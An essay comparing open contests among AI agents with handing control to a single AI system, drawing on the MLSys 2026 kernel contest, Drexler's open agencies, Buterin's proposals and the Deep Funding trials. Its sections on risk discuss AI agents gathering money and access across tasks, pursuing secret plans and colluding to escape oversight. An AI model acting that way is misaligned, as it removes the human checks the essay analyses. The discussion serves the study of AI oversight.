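# Open competitions among AI agents as an alternative to a single optimizer

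## What a contest among AI agents is and what it is meant to avoid

In a contest among AI agents, a sponsor posts a task, a scoring rule and a prize, lets many AI systems submit solutions, and pays them according to their scores. Sponsors used this format long before AI. The British Parliament offered a prize in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea, and Netflix offered a million dollars in 2006 for better film recommendations. AI systems can now write, test and rewrite a program with little or no help, and in 2026 several sponsors ran contests in which they did much of the work.

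Some people who worry about advanced AI are interested in these contests for reasons beyond buying software cheaply. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed open competition among AI systems, under human judgement, as an alternative to handing decisions to a single system. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that many separate AI services could do whatever a single superintelligent agent could do.

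### One round from start to finish

The sponsor of a contest among AI agents might want a program to run faster. At MLSys 2026, a conference on computer systems for machine learning, that program was a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip and does one part of the arithmetic behind an AI model. Specialists usually do the work of speeding up a kernel.

*SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the contest's tracks, each devoted to a different version of attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the words before it. Each track had one mode in which an AI agent ran the whole process and another in which a human directed the agent. According to the contest page, *MLSys 2026 Competition*, teams of up to five people had until 15 February to register, received computing credits for the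 contest's chips, and had to submit their kernels by 24 April and a short technical report a week later. The contest received 245 submissions.

The entrants searched for solutions between registration and the deadline. Kamahori's team, from the University of Washington, used two commercial coding agents interchangeably, one running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on OpenAI's GPT 5.5. The agent first wrote a correct version in a language that makes GPU code quick to write. It translated that version into a lower-level language that allows finer control, then repeatedly measured where the time went, guessed at a cause, and edited the code. In the directed mode, a human gave brief guidance, such as telling the agent to look at a particular counter. In the other mode, the agent also set the strategy. No human wrote or edited any of the kernel code in either mode.

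The organizers scored the submissions for correctness and speed on the same type of NVIDIA chip and selected winners by track and mode. The Washington team took one first place, one second and one third. The prizes were graphics cards and free conference registration. Other sponsors pay cash. AMD's *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* (2026) offered a prize pool of $1.1 million for faster AI software on the company's own chips, which partly explains why a chip maker would sponsor a contest.

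The last step, using the result, takes further work after a winner is chosen. In *FlashInfer-Bench*, the benchmark behind the kernel contest, Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026) note that fitting AI-written kernels into working systems remains hard. They built a framework to connect generation, testing and deployment. In LMSYS's *Agent-Assisted SGLang Development* (2026), the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, list a follow-on project that applies a winning entry's agent workflow to SGLang's own kernels. The project's public summary includes ten kernel tasks for one type of workload. In this case, the contest produced a search method that was at least as useful as any particular kernel.

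### Scores, true value and agents

The scoring rule gives each submission x a score s(x), and the prize depends on that score. The submission's true value v(x) is what it is worth to the sponsor. A sponsor who takes the top entry picks the x with the largest s(x) and receives v(x), minus the prize and the cost of running the contest. So s(x) has to track v(x) near the top of the ranking, where entrants have tried hardest to raise their scores. A rule that ranks ordinary work well may still fail there.

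A contest's score can leave out some of its organizer's goals without anyone doing anything wrong. In the contest that OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes, entrants had to build the best small language model within a 16-megabyte limit and ten minutes of training on eight high-end chips. The score was the model's prediction error on text outside its training data. OpenAI also hoped to engage researchers and spot people worth hiring, which the score did not measure. Other goals are hard to score at all. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), a study of AI agents on research tasks, points out that in some fields a real conceptual advance would shift the measured result by only a small constant, which random variation between runs could easily hide. A contest on such a problem might well rank the advance below a lucky attempt.

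Optimizers are easily confused with goal-directed agents. An optimizer is a process that searches among options for those that rank high on some objective, while a goal-directed agent is a system that chooses its actions over time to bring about outcomes it favours. A contest as a whole is plainly an optimizer, since hundreds of entrants generate options and the sponsor keeps the best, but that does not settle whether it is also an agent.

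Drexler (2018), in a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, said that "agent" has no sharp definition and that he would use the word for a system that is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning, and interacts with the world. His example of a highly capable system that isn't an agent is a translator, which might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives to translate a book but would still be a function from one string of text to another. The coding agents in the kernel contest are agents in his sense, because they plan, act, look at the result and plan again. Any protection such a contest gives against a dangerous agent therefore has to come from the limits on each entrant's task and from the way the sponsor divides up the work.

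### The case against one AI in charge

Without a contest, a company could hand a single AI system its whole engineering programme, including the kernels, chip purchases, hiring and the decision about what to build next.

A single optimizer's errors would go largely unchecked. According to Drexler, engineers normally analyse a complex design by several methods, compare rival proposals, send it out for independent review, and have one team attack another's work. All of these checks need independent people or systems. If one AI both drafts and assesses a plan, a bias in its judgement affects both steps, and nobody has a second opinion of similar quality to compare with its own.

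A system in charge of many tasks can also plan across them. A program built only to finish one kernel has little use for extra money or access, but a system that runs for years with a broad goal might find both useful for nearly anything it does later. It could acquire them a little at a time, in each task. In an essay on what he calls open agencies, Drexler contrasts open-ended goals, which may motivate secret plans to gain power, with bounded tasks that have a deadline and a budget. He adds that a single agent's plans may be internal and unreadable, and that people may get only one chance to set the goals of an agent that has become dominant.

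A single system also gives power to whoever trains or updates it. If one AI makes decisions across a company or a government, a person who can retrain it can change all of those decisions at once, perhaps without anyone noticing. In his talk, Drexler said he worried less about whether a firm's AI would be aligned with the firm than about whether the firm was aligned with everyone else's interests. A contest only partly removes this power, because many entrants may share a base model, the trained AI model underneath an entrant. The base model in the Washington team's entry came from one of two companies.

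Drexler's objection to using a single agent applies to broad, consequential work, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He considers a single agent efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks such as playing a board game or driving a car. Writing a kernel is also a narrow task, so the 2026 contests took place where little of the danger was present. Their success is stronger evidence that such contests can be run than that they protect anybody.

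There is also the practical objection that rivals who let an AI decide will move faster, so everyone may end up doing the same. Drexler accepts this for missile defence and high-frequency trading, where speed decides the outcome, but denies it for strategy, where quality matters more. He argues that a system able to make excellent strategic decisions could equally well offer people excellent options to choose from. This seems right, but it assumes that people can tell an excellent option from one that merely looks excellent, a distinction that the scoring rule has to make in a contest.

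### Search, choice and authority

A single AI in charge does three jobs that could be separated. It searches for solutions, chooses among them, and has the authority to act on its choice, for example by installing code, spending money, or signing an order.

The kernel contest separated search, selection and authority almost by accident. Entrants searched for kernels, and the organizers chose among them by running every kernel on the same type of hardware. The prize was a graphics card and did not include the right to install anything on anyone's servers. Drexler describes a similar process for engineering design in general, in which AI systems generate, simulate and score candidate designs, and only those that survive screening and comparison with competing designs go into use. His open-agency essay assigns the jobs explicitly. Some models propose plans, various critics help people select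 one, and other agents carry it out in small steps under a budget.

Authority is the part a sponsor can most directly control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. On this scale, a sponsor can admit an extremely capable system to the search and remain the approver of everything that follows.

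It is harder for people to keep control of choosing among the entries. During Parameter Golf, OpenAI at times received hundreds of submissions a day, more than its staff could inspect by hand while keeping the leaderboard up to date. It built a triage bot on Codex, its own coding agent, to watch incoming entries and flag some for human review. People still ruled on the flagged entries, but the bot influenced which ones they looked at. The division of jobs also doesn't require a different system for each job. Drexler says that his scheme describes roles, and that large models of any capability could in principle fill any or all of them. If an entrant and a judge use the same base model, they might share the same blind spots, and the sponsor would then lose most of the independent check that separate jobs were meant to provide.

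A sceptic could go further and say that entrants, judge and sponsor together amount to one big agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The sceptic might infer that a group of rational AI systems must be maximizing something as well. Drexler replies that the conditions are very weak for an individual system. One that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it never gets the chance to be inconsistent. A group of rational agents need not meet them, since there is no standard way to add up different agents' utilities, and rational agents often reach a result that they all like less than some available alternative. He also makes a simpler and perhaps better point, which is that a client facing several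 agents, unlike a client facing one, can take a question to one of them or to its competitor.

He does not claim that this settles the matter. He concedes that people could combine AI services into a unitary agent, that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that evolutionary pressure can produce powerful agents nobody intended. This last worry applies to repeated selection of winners.

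### Markets, teams and debates

Several other arrangements also set many AI systems to work on a problem, and each gives the sponsor something different.

In a standing market, buyers pay for AI services as they need them and each buyer judges the result, with no closing date or common test. Success depends on demand, and Drexler warns that AI developers who compete for demand have a reason to produce appealing advice, which will often be harmful. A contest replaces the buyer's impression with a test fixed in advance. This helps only if appealing but harmful advice is less likely to pass the test than to satisfy a buyer.

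Agents in a team share what they find. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* compares a group of agents that communicate while working on the same task with the best result from the same number working alone, which is in effect a contest without a prize. It took a pool of 13 independent agents to match the solve rate of a communicating team of three, and 33 to match a team of five, so working independently required between four and seven times as many agents for the same result. In return, a sponsor who keeps the agents independent prevents one agent's mistake from spreading to all the others.

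Real events can mix competition with cooperation. In the *Efficient Gemma Challenge*, agents tried to make one of Google's open models produce text as fast as possible on a fixed chip. The event had a leaderboard and a private set of prompts for verifying the leaders, but the agents also had a shared message board and instructions to coordinate. According to chiku-inu, a participant who wrote up the event, more than a hundred agents and humans took part over six days in June 2026 and raised the speed about fivefold. It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from rivalry and how much from the message board.

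A contest differs from a debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge rules on the arguments. Debate suits questions for which nobody can write a test. A contest needs a test, but its entrants do not need to be persuasive because the sponsor can run what they submit. A sponsor can also combine the two by bringing in AI critics to attack the leading entries before choosing one.

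### Two questions and four failures

Does a contest keep the benefits of optimization by giving the sponsor better solutions than it would otherwise have found? And does it avoid a concentrated agent, a single system that searches, chooses and acts?

A contest can fail in four ways that bear on the answers. In specification gaming, an entrant earns a high score by satisfying the scoring rule but not the sponsor's purpose. In winner overfitting, the winning score is too high because the entrant fitted its work to the particular test, or because the sponsor picked the luckiest of many results. In duplicated effort, many entrants explore the same idea, though the sponsor can use only one copy of it. In collusion, entrants coordinate to benefit themselves at the sponsor's expense. Collusion threatens both hopes at once, because entrants who coordinate well enough stop competing and may amount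 to the single agent that the sponsor set out to avoid.

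## Proposed designs and the Deep Funding trials

In his February 2025 essay *AI as the Engine, Humans as the Steering Wheel*, Vitalik Buterin credits democratic organizations with avoiding concentrated power, but notes that most voters put little thought into decisions they can barely affect, and that many just copy somebody influential. He proposes that people supply a small amount of careful judgement, perhaps a few hundred bits, and that AI systems apply it to a very large number of cases.

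The easy approach is to write a group's wishes into one AI model's instructions and give the model control of the group's money. Buterin expects many groups to do this and thinks the result will often be good enough, but he objects to it for institutions that have to last.

### Simple rules and clever players

Such institutions need what he calls credible neutrality, meaning that people who disagree with each other can all see that the rules favour nobody. He says the rules should be simple, rarely change, and not single out particular people or outcomes, and that anyone should be able to read them and verify that the operators follow them.

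In his view, a large language model meets none of these. Training gives it preferences, some of them surprising, about particular people and outcomes. Its developer can publish its weights, the numbers that training produces, but nobody can tell from reading them what the model will do. He estimates that the model is about as complex as all American federal, state and local law combined. Because the field moves so fast, the group would have to replace the model about every three months.

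Buterin proposes instead that a simple mechanism set the rules and that AIs compete under them. Markets already work roughly like this, since property law is fairly crude and the intelligence comes from the people who trade under it. A competitor could be a language model, a swarm of them, or a person working with one, and the mechanism's designer doesn't need to know which. When a better model appears, its owner can enter it without any change to the rules.

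The idea relies on answers being much easier to check than to find, as with a sudoku. The models are still opaque, but a rival can now beat them, which is an improvement on a single model that nobody can replace. The sponsor still has to choose the questions and the people who check the answers, and neutral rules won't help much if those people share a bias.

### Futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson proposed one mechanism of this type, futarchy, in 2000, under the slogan that people should vote on values but bet on beliefs. Voters choose a measure of success, and traders in a betting market then judge which policy is likely to raise it.

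Suppose a software foundation votes to judge itself by how many developers use its tools in two years, and someone proposes that it pay for a new compiler. Traders bet on the number of developers if the foundation pays, and separately on the number if it doesn't. If the prices imply 12,000 developers with the compiler and 11,000 without, the foundation pays. The market operator refunds the bets on the option not taken and settles the others two years later, based on the actual number of developers.

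The traders have the hard job of predicting a policy's effect, which AI systems can do at least as well as people. The voters only have to agree on a measure and count. Buterin also has them change the measure if players start to game it.

Futarchy's prices reflect what traders expect to follow a decision, which may differ from what the decision causes. If traders think the foundation will pay for a compiler only in a good year, the price conditional on payment will be higher even if the compiler is useless. Futarchy also needs a countable outcome, and two years is a long time to wait for feedback.

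### Distilled human judgement

Buterin's other mechanism, which he calls distilled human judgement, doesn't require this wait. It suits problems made up of many similar questions, such as how much credit each of a million contributors deserves or which posts on a forum break its rules. Entrants answer every question, while a jury carefully answers a small sample, perhaps a hundred. The sponsor then uses the entry, or combination of entries, that best matches the jury's answers.

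For dividing credit, a juror compares two projects, A and B, and gives a ratio r, meaning that B deserves r times as much as A. An entrant's list assigns every project a weight, written x_A, x_B and so on. The entrant's penalty is the sum, over all the jury's comparisons, of

(log x_B − log x_A − log r)²

and the lowest total wins. Only ratios matter, so doubling every weight in a list changes nothing.

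Suppose the jury judges B to be worth twice as much as A, and an entrant's weights make it worth three times as much. The natural logarithms of 3 and 2 are 1.099 and 0.693, which differ by 0.405, and the penalty is the square of that difference, about 0.16. An entrant who put the ratio at 4 to 3 would get the same penalty, because that estimate is too low by the same factor. An entrant who reversed the order, with A worth twice as much as B, would get a penalty of 1.92, nearly twelve times as large.

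Buterin suggests splitting the prize among entrants by finding the weighted average of their lists that best fits the jury's answers, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Each entrant would receive a share of the prize equal to its list's weight. In his toy example, the best mixture was roughly 0.8 of a list by the model DeepSeek and 0.2 of one by Claude, and it fitted the jury's answers better than either list alone.

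This rule removes the reward for entering the same list twice. If the entrant with the 0.8 list submits an exact copy, the best-fitting average doesn't change, because any two coefficients that add up to 0.8 produce the same mixture. The two copies together earn what the single list did before. Somebody else could still copy the list and take part of the 0.8, so entries have to stay secret until the deadline. The rule also doesn't fully remove the reward for near-copies, because their small differences might combine to fit the jury slightly better.

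### Drexler's separate roles

A sample of jury answers is of little use for one-off decisions. Drexler's open agency is better suited to them. In this design, separate AI systems propose, advise on, execute and oversee plans, while people choose among them.

For instance, a city that wanted flood protection might give the same brief and budget to several AI systems from different developers. Each would propose a plan, such as building a barrier, installing pumps or buying low-lying land. Other systems would check the plans for mistakes, estimate their costs and explain to the council how they differ. The council would choose one, ask for changes or request new plans. Once the council had approved a plan, another group of systems would carry it out, each with a limited task, a budget and a deadline, while others checked their work against the plan.

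A critic in this arrangement can do well by finding a fault in a rival's work. Drexler also argues that such systems would struggle to collude, though this depends a good deal on how different they really are.

Drexler's scheme requires much more of people than Buterin's. Buterin's jurors answer a few sample questions and a formula extends their judgement to the rest, so the method can cover a million decisions. Drexler's council has to understand each important choice, which it can do for a flood barrier but not for a million small grants. The advisers have a lot of influence because the council will see the plans largely through their explanations.

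### A contest over 45 projects

Deep Funding tries to run Buterin's method with real money. Open-source programs rely on other open-source programs, whose developers often go unpaid, and the project tries to estimate how much credit each program deserves for Ethereum. Deep Funding's *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement* describes a graph of which programs depend on which, an open contest to assign weights to the graph's links, and a jury that spot-checks a random sample. The project originally aimed for 15,000 weights.

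*GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* describes an early side contest that did not use the jury. In spring 2025, entrants had 36 hours to predict how $1.5 million would be divided among the projects in a funding round at Gitcoin, an organization that supports open-source software. Eleven valid entries competed for $10,000. David Gasquez won with an error of 0.016, compared with 0.034 for the last-place entry and about 0.04 for random guessing. The leading models mostly used XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Their inputs included the number of donors to each project in past rounds and the amount they gave.

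That contest scored models against the actual results of the funding round, so a low error showed that a model could predict which projects would get money, not whether they deserved it. The organizers thought the predictions could help detect faked support, since a project that did far better than predicted might have faked its own. A forum reader who had seen no demand for simulated funding rounds asked who would pay for them.

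The main contest, which used a jury, opened the same year. *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the organizers' call for write-ups, offered $30,000 in prizes and $20,000 for ideas that improved the contest's design. Entrants had to explain their methods publicly to be paid. By autumn, the task had shrunk to assigning weights to 45 repositories, each holding one project's code. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a later update from the organizers, reports 30 entries and about 700 jury comparisons, and says the winning model's weights determined how the projects shared the money.

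Simple methods performed well. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, duemelin ignored all outside data and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 374 comparisons. The model gives each of the 45 projects a single strength and predicts each comparison from the difference between two strengths. Another entrant in the same thread, kwachunling, trained a neural network on the graph of comparisons and reached the provisional top ten, but earned nothing on the final, hidden comparisons because the network had overfitted.

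duemelin's result also says something about the jury. After the best possible fit, the average squared error was still 4.22, which corresponds to missing a typical juror's ratio by a factor of nearly eight. No other set of 45 weights could have done better on those comparisons. Most of the error came from jurors who contradicted each other, or themselves, and a cleverer entrant could not have removed it.

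### Trouble with the jury

Allan Niemerg, who later took over collecting jury data, reviewed the trial's comparisons and found much the same thing. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, he counts about 650 comparisons, made by 45 jurors over nine months. When two jurors judged the same pair, they disagreed about which project should rank higher 40 percent of the time. Jurors also exaggerated the differences between projects. Their median ratio was 5 to 1, but the weights that best reconciled everyone's answers implied a median of only 1.8 to 1.

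One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the organizers combined this rating with the other answers, Solidity's share was about a quarter of all the funding. The juror couldn't see this effect in the interface, so nobody knows whether they intended it.

The scoring formula gives such answers a lot of weight. An entrant who gave a reasonable estimate of 5 to 1 where the answer was 999 to 1 would receive a penalty of 28, as much as 170 errors of the size in the earlier example. To reduce this effect, the organizers used the Huber loss, which squares small errors but penalizes large ones only in proportion to their size. With a typical setting, the 999 to 1 answer would still count as much as 58 of those small errors.

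Niemerg built a new app, called Verdict, which showed jurors an AI-written summary of each project, the feature they liked most. Although Buterin publicized the launch in December 2025, only about 50 people had logged in after three months, and 20 had finished. Nearly all the judgements about dependencies came from sessions in which the programme's lead, Devansh Mehta, met or called a project's maintainers. Niemerg concluded that motivation was the main constraint and suggested that a project should be eligible for money only if somebody from the project had served as a juror.

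The app had another feature that seems to me more troubling than the low turnout.

The app showed an AI's suggested answer beside each comparison. These suggestions came largely from weights that Gasquez, who won the 2025 side contest, had worked out, and Niemerg had told the AI to depart from those weights less than 10 percent of the time. For dependencies, the app filled in a full set of AI-generated weights, and maintainers typically corrected four to seven of them. Several maintainers said the AI had picked the right top dependencies, but they had seen its list before giving their own opinion.

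In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas reasoned that most jurors would change only a few of the numbers an AI had pre-filled for them, so he based his entry mainly on those numbers. Another entrant in that thread trained an XGBoost model on 45 features and found that a dependency's rank in the pre-filled list accounted for 60 percent of the model's predictive gain. A jury is useful to a contest because it is independent of the entrants, but here entrants could score well partly by predicting what an AI had already suggested to the jury.

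### From a model contest to a market

By the autumn of 2025 the organizers were moving from prizes to betting. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a prediction market in which traders buy tokens tied to projects. Each token later pays one cent for each percent of credit the jury gives its project, so a token bought for 3 cents pays 5 cents if the jury awards the project 5 percent.

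They give four reasons for the change. Under ranked prizes, a builder gains by entering several different models and collecting on whichever happens to do well, while a trader has to risk money on every prediction. Traders can also stick to the projects they know, whereas the contest required a weight for every project. A market that reopens on a schedule takes less work to run, and it keeps the weights up to date. Buterin's payment rule was meant to solve a problem close to the first one, but the contests paid the top of a leaderboard instead of using that rule.

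Yeung and colleagues also hope that the market will be more accurate than its jury. A juror's answer is the project's true share plus some bias. If traders don't know who will sit on the jury, they can't predict individual jurors' quirks, so their best bet is the true share. This doesn't remove biases that most of the likely jurors share. If Ethereum developers tend to favour famous projects, a sensible trader will bet on them too.

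The first market ran alongside the 2025 contest and used the same jury answers. Traders bet more than $10,000 on their predictions. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organizers found this encouraging, but with so few traders and one set of answers, luck could explain much of the result. The organizers had supplied about $44,000 so that traders would always have someone to trade with. They got back about $38,000 and regard the roughly $6,000 difference as what they paid for the information.

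The next round, Gitcoin's GG24, had $350,000 to distribute. The model that had won the trial's contest to predict weights for 45 projects now helped decide which other projects were eligible for funding. It chose 80 of 201 new candidates, and the organizers cut these to 53 by hand. They then added 44 repositories from the trial and Deep Funding's own repository, for a total of 98. The model also set the market's opening prices.

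Three sets of markets then divide the money. In the first, a project whose price implies 10 percent of the credit is allotted $35,000. The second estimates how much of the project's value is original. If the estimate is 80 percent, the project keeps $28,000, and the third set splits the other $7,000 among the programs the project depends on.

*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* argues that this discourages cheating, because a project that bids up its own price will lose money when the jury's answers arrive, and traders who bet against it will profit. This only works if enough traders notice and have enough money to push the price back. At the time of the update, model builders had placed only $1,500 in trades. An extra percentage point of share would bring a project $3,500 before its dependencies took their part, so it could lose a fair amount on its bets and still come out ahead.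 The organizers also note that prices hardly move when too much money is supplied to the market and swing wildly when there is too little.

### A nearly perfect score

Model contests continued alongside the market in 2026, partly to recruit traders. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the call for write-ups, offered $10,000 for the best explanations, and the contest on dependencies had another $5,000 in prizes. In Level I, entrants submitted weights for the 98 repositories. An entry's score was the sum of the absolute differences between its weights and the jury's, so lower scores were better.

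Achankun, writing in the same thread, reported a score of about 0.00000000005 and first place on the leaderboard. According to the write-up, three months of work had reduced the error from 0.43 to 0.26. Then, on 3 June 2026, the organizers published the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 repositories. Achankun copied them into the entry and gave each of the other 48 a weight close to zero.

The score therefore measures how exactly an entry reproduced public answers, and contains no information about the 48 repositories whose weights were still hidden. The entry would have been a terrible way to spend $350,000, since each of those 48 projects would have received less than a hundredth of a cent. Achankun's ranking was also provisional. Another entrant, in third place with a similar method, was still waiting for the final results when the contest closed on 19 June.

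Scores from before the release are more informative. Half of an entry's error is the share of the money it would allocate differently from the jury, because each misallocated dollar is counted twice, once for the project that should have received it and once for the project that did.

| Level I entry | Error | Money placed differently from the jury |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the 2025 trial (Achankun) | 0.430 | 21% |
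| Market prices alone (Ash) | 0.388 | 19% |
| Hand-set adjustments, tuned on the leaderboard (Achankun) | 0.299 | 15% |
| AI-gathered facts about projects, tuned on the leaderboard (Ash) | 0.250 | 13% |
| Published jury weights copied in (Achankun) | 0.00000000005 | 0% |

Even the better figures slightly overstate the entries' accuracy, because entrants had adjusted their models after seeing earlier scores. Ash, an entrant who documented dozens of failed attempts, also tested a model by hiding each published weight in turn and predicting it from the rest. The error was about 0.24. A simpler model by another entrant scored 0.48 on a similar test. That entrant had expected the jury to favour programs that many others depend on, but found a slight tendency the other way. Jurors gave the most credit to finished products and specifications, which few other programs use as components.

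The contest on dependencies ended similarly, with less data. Entrants had to submit 3,677 weights across 83 repositories, and shortly before the deadline the organizers published the jury's answers for three of those repositories. One entrant, who had led for days with an error of 0.16, complained that anybody could now get a perfect score. Another entrant, bobs, copied the published answers into three quite different models and scored 0.0000 with each. When bobs hid the answers for one of the three repositories and predicted them from the other two, the best model had errors between 1.1 and 1.3 on a scale that ends at 2, which means it would have misallocated more than half of the money.

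### Were the allocations any good?

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the allocations that Deep Funding produced. The closest is Ash's test of the market prices, which the GG24 round uses to divide its $350,000. The prices allocated about a fifth of the money differently from the jury. Ash ran the test before the market closed and included only the repositories on the public leaderboard, so the final prices may be better. The test suggests that, at that stage, the market predicted the jury less accurately than the better contest entries did.

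The jurors often disagreed with each other, so agreement with the jury is a modest standard. A stronger test would be to have a fresh panel, without seeing AI suggestions, compare the final allocation with one from an ordinary grants committee. Even if the panel had no preference, the contest might be worth running because it might be cheaper or cover more projects.

The trials also fell short of Buterin's own four conditions. The data and many of the methods were public, which satisfies one of them. But a committee of three named people decided which jury answers counted. Two of them also helped with the jury process, and the third was a round operator. The organizers added their own repository to the list of recipients by hand. The design is hard to call simple, since it has three linked markets and a model that screens applicants, and the rules changed several times, sometimes during a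 contest. Some of this is normal for a pilot. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* reports that Buterin thinks the instincts behind Deep Funding are right but that it needs structural changes.

The GG24 money was due to be paid only after the following Gitcoin round ended. It would go to about 3,000 repositories, most of them small dependencies, and the organizers were not sure how many owners would claim it.

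## How much capability many entrants add

Deep Funding's first side contest had 11 valid entries, the MLSys kernel contest had 245, and OpenAI's Parameter Golf had more than 2,000. A sponsor who wants one good solution will discard nearly all of these entries, but the contest can still be worthwhile because the best of many attempts is usually much better than a typical one, even when all entrants are equally skilled. The gap depends on how widely the attempts vary and how hard entrants try when they have many rivals.

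### The best of many attempts

Suppose the quality of each attempt is an independent random draw from a normal distribution, or bell curve. About two thirds of attempts then fall within one standard deviation of the average. The expected quality of a single attempt is the average. With ten attempts, the chance that all of them fall below average is 1 in 1,024, and the expected best is 1.54 standard deviations above average. The expected best rises to 2.51 standard deviations above average with 100 attempts and 3.24 with 1,000.

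The returns from adding entrants diminish quickly. The first nine extra entrants add 1.54 standard deviations, the next 90 add 0.97, and the next 900 add 0.73. A new entrant helps only if it beats every earlier one, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance of doing that.

These gains are measured in standard deviations, so they are larger when outcomes vary widely. If a typical attempt makes a program 50 percent faster, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the best of ten should make it about 81 percent faster and the best of 1,000 about 115 percent. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 1,000 would make it only about 56 percent faster. In that case, a sponsor who pays to test every entry should admit far fewer entrants.

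The shape of the distribution also matters, particularly at the top. The table gives the expected best quality, in standard deviations above the average, for three shapes. The first is the uniform distribution, in which every value in a fixed range is equally likely, so quality has a hard ceiling. The last is the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the normal and is common in models of research contests.

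| Entrants | Hard ceiling | Normal | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 3.59 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 5.39 |

If scores have a hard ceiling, entrants after the first hundred add almost nothing. Kernels may be like this, since the chip limits how fast any program can run. Under the Gumbel distribution, every tenfold increase in entrants raises the expected best score by the same amount, so a very large contest might be worth holding for a problem where a rare idea is far better than the usual ones.

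All of these figures depend on the sponsor recognizing the best entry and on the attempts being independent. Entrants who share a base model will often try the same things, so a thousand of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent attempts.

### How rivals reduce effort

So far, we have assumed that each entrant tries equally hard no matter how many others compete. In the standard economic model, which Corchón surveys in *The theory of contests*, effort depends on the number of entrants. Each entrant chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning is its share of total spending.

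*Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1996) gives a reason to take this rule seriously for research. If every unit of money buys one random draw and the highest draw wins, each draw is equally likely to be the winner. An entrant who makes 30 of 100 draws therefore wins 30 percent of the time.

An entrant who spends x while its rivals together spend R expects to make

V·x/(x + R) − x

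from a prize of V. It should keep spending until another unit adds exactly one unit of expected prize money, which happens when V·R/(x + R)² = 1. If all n entrants are alike, R is (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

x = (n − 1)V/n².

Together they spend (n − 1)V/n, and each expects a profit of V/n².

With a prize of 100 and 4 entrants, each entrant spends 18.75, for a total of 75, and expects a profit of 6.25. With 20 entrants, each spends 4.75. The total rises to 95, and each entrant's expected profit falls to 0.25.

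If one unit of money buys one run of an AI system, the sponsor gets the best of 75 runs in the small contest and the best of 95 in the large one. If quality is normally distributed, the 20 extra runs raise the expected quality of the best run by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The total number of runs never exceeds 100, however many people enter. A sponsor who spent the prize money on 100 runs of its own would do slightly better than with any contest.

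So in this model a contest adds no capability that the sponsor couldn't buy directly. Any advantage has to come from things the model leaves out. Entrants may have different ideas or spend more than the prize justifies, or the sponsor may be unable to buy the work directly. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, starts from the premise that a sponsor often can't write a contract for research, because it can't observe researchers' inputs and a court can't verify the results.

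### Compute as effort

An AI agent's effort is mostly compute, and its owner decides how much to buy. The contest model arguably fits compute better than human effort, because compute has a price and buys a countable number of runs. An owner who would pay for 19 runs against three rivals would pay for about 5 runs against nineteen rivals.

The effect is weaker if somebody else pays for the compute. Runpod, a cloud computing company, supplied $1 million of compute for Parameter Golf, and the MLSys organizers gave out computing credits. An owner who can't use the credits for anything else has no reason to hold them back when more rivals appear. Each new entrant then adds attempts without reducing anyone else's, though the contest's backers are paying for compute as well as a prize.

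Cheap entry has the opposite effect. If it costs 1 to enter a contest with a prize of 100, each entrant's expected profit of V/n² covers that cost for up to 10 entrants. If coding agents cut the entry cost to 0.01, there is room for 100 entrants, and each will buy only about one run. Some owners will spend more because they want something besides the prize, such as publicity for an agent they hope to sell.

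### Whether to open the doors

Early theory favoured small contests. Taylor found that free entry is not optimal, because each researcher's equilibrium effort falls as the sponsor admits more researchers. Fullerton and McAfee showed that a sponsor who wants a given total amount of research, and who can charge for entry, pays least by admitting two entrants.

Their result depends on each entrant having a fixed cost of taking part. Suppose the sponsor wants 75 runs at a cost of 1 each, and every entrant has a fixed cost of 2. With two identical entrants, a prize of 150 will produce the 75 runs. Each entrant expects a profit of 35.5, which the sponsor can take back as an entry fee, so the contest costs the sponsor 79 in total, 75 for the runs and 4 for the two fixed costs. Ten entrants would raise the total to 95, because the sponsor would cover ten fixed costs for the same amount of research.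 The sponsor can't admit only one entrant, because a lone entrant would win without doing any runs.

When entrants differ in cost, the proof also requires that the highest entrant's cost, relative to the average, not fall as the number of entrants grows. For AI entrants, the fixed cost may matter more than this condition. If the fixed cost fell to 0.1, the two-entrant contest would cost 75.2 and the ten-entrant contest 76, so the sponsor would have little reason to limit entry.

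*Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) changed the sponsor's objective so that it could be the quality of the best entry, the average entry, or a mixture of the two. A sales manager who runs a contest wants everybody to sell more, but a research department can accept any number of useless ideas if one is brilliant.

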